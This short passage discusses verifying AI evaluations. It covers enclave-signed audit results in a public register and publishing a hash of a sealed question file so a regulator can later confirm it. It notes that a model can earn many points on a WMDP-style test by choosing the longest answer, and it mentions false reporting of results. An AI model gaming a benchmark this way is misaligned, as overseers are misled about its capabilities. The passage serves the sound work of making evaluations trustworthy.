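*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing signed results from enclaves in a public register. Users could then check that the model they are using is the one that passed, which would prevent the false reporting that hashmarks allow. But the signature would prove only that a particular program had tested a particular model with particular questions. An enclave would produce a valid signature for a WMDP score, for example, even though a model could earn many of the points by choosing the longest answer.

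Someone independent still has to read the questions, and a hash could help here too. Before a sealed test, the evaluator could publish one hash of the whole question file. Nobody could recover a file that long from its hash by guessing, although they might recover a single answer that way. A regulator who later received the file could use the hash to confirm that it was the one the evaluator had used, and then have other experts judge whether the questions were good.
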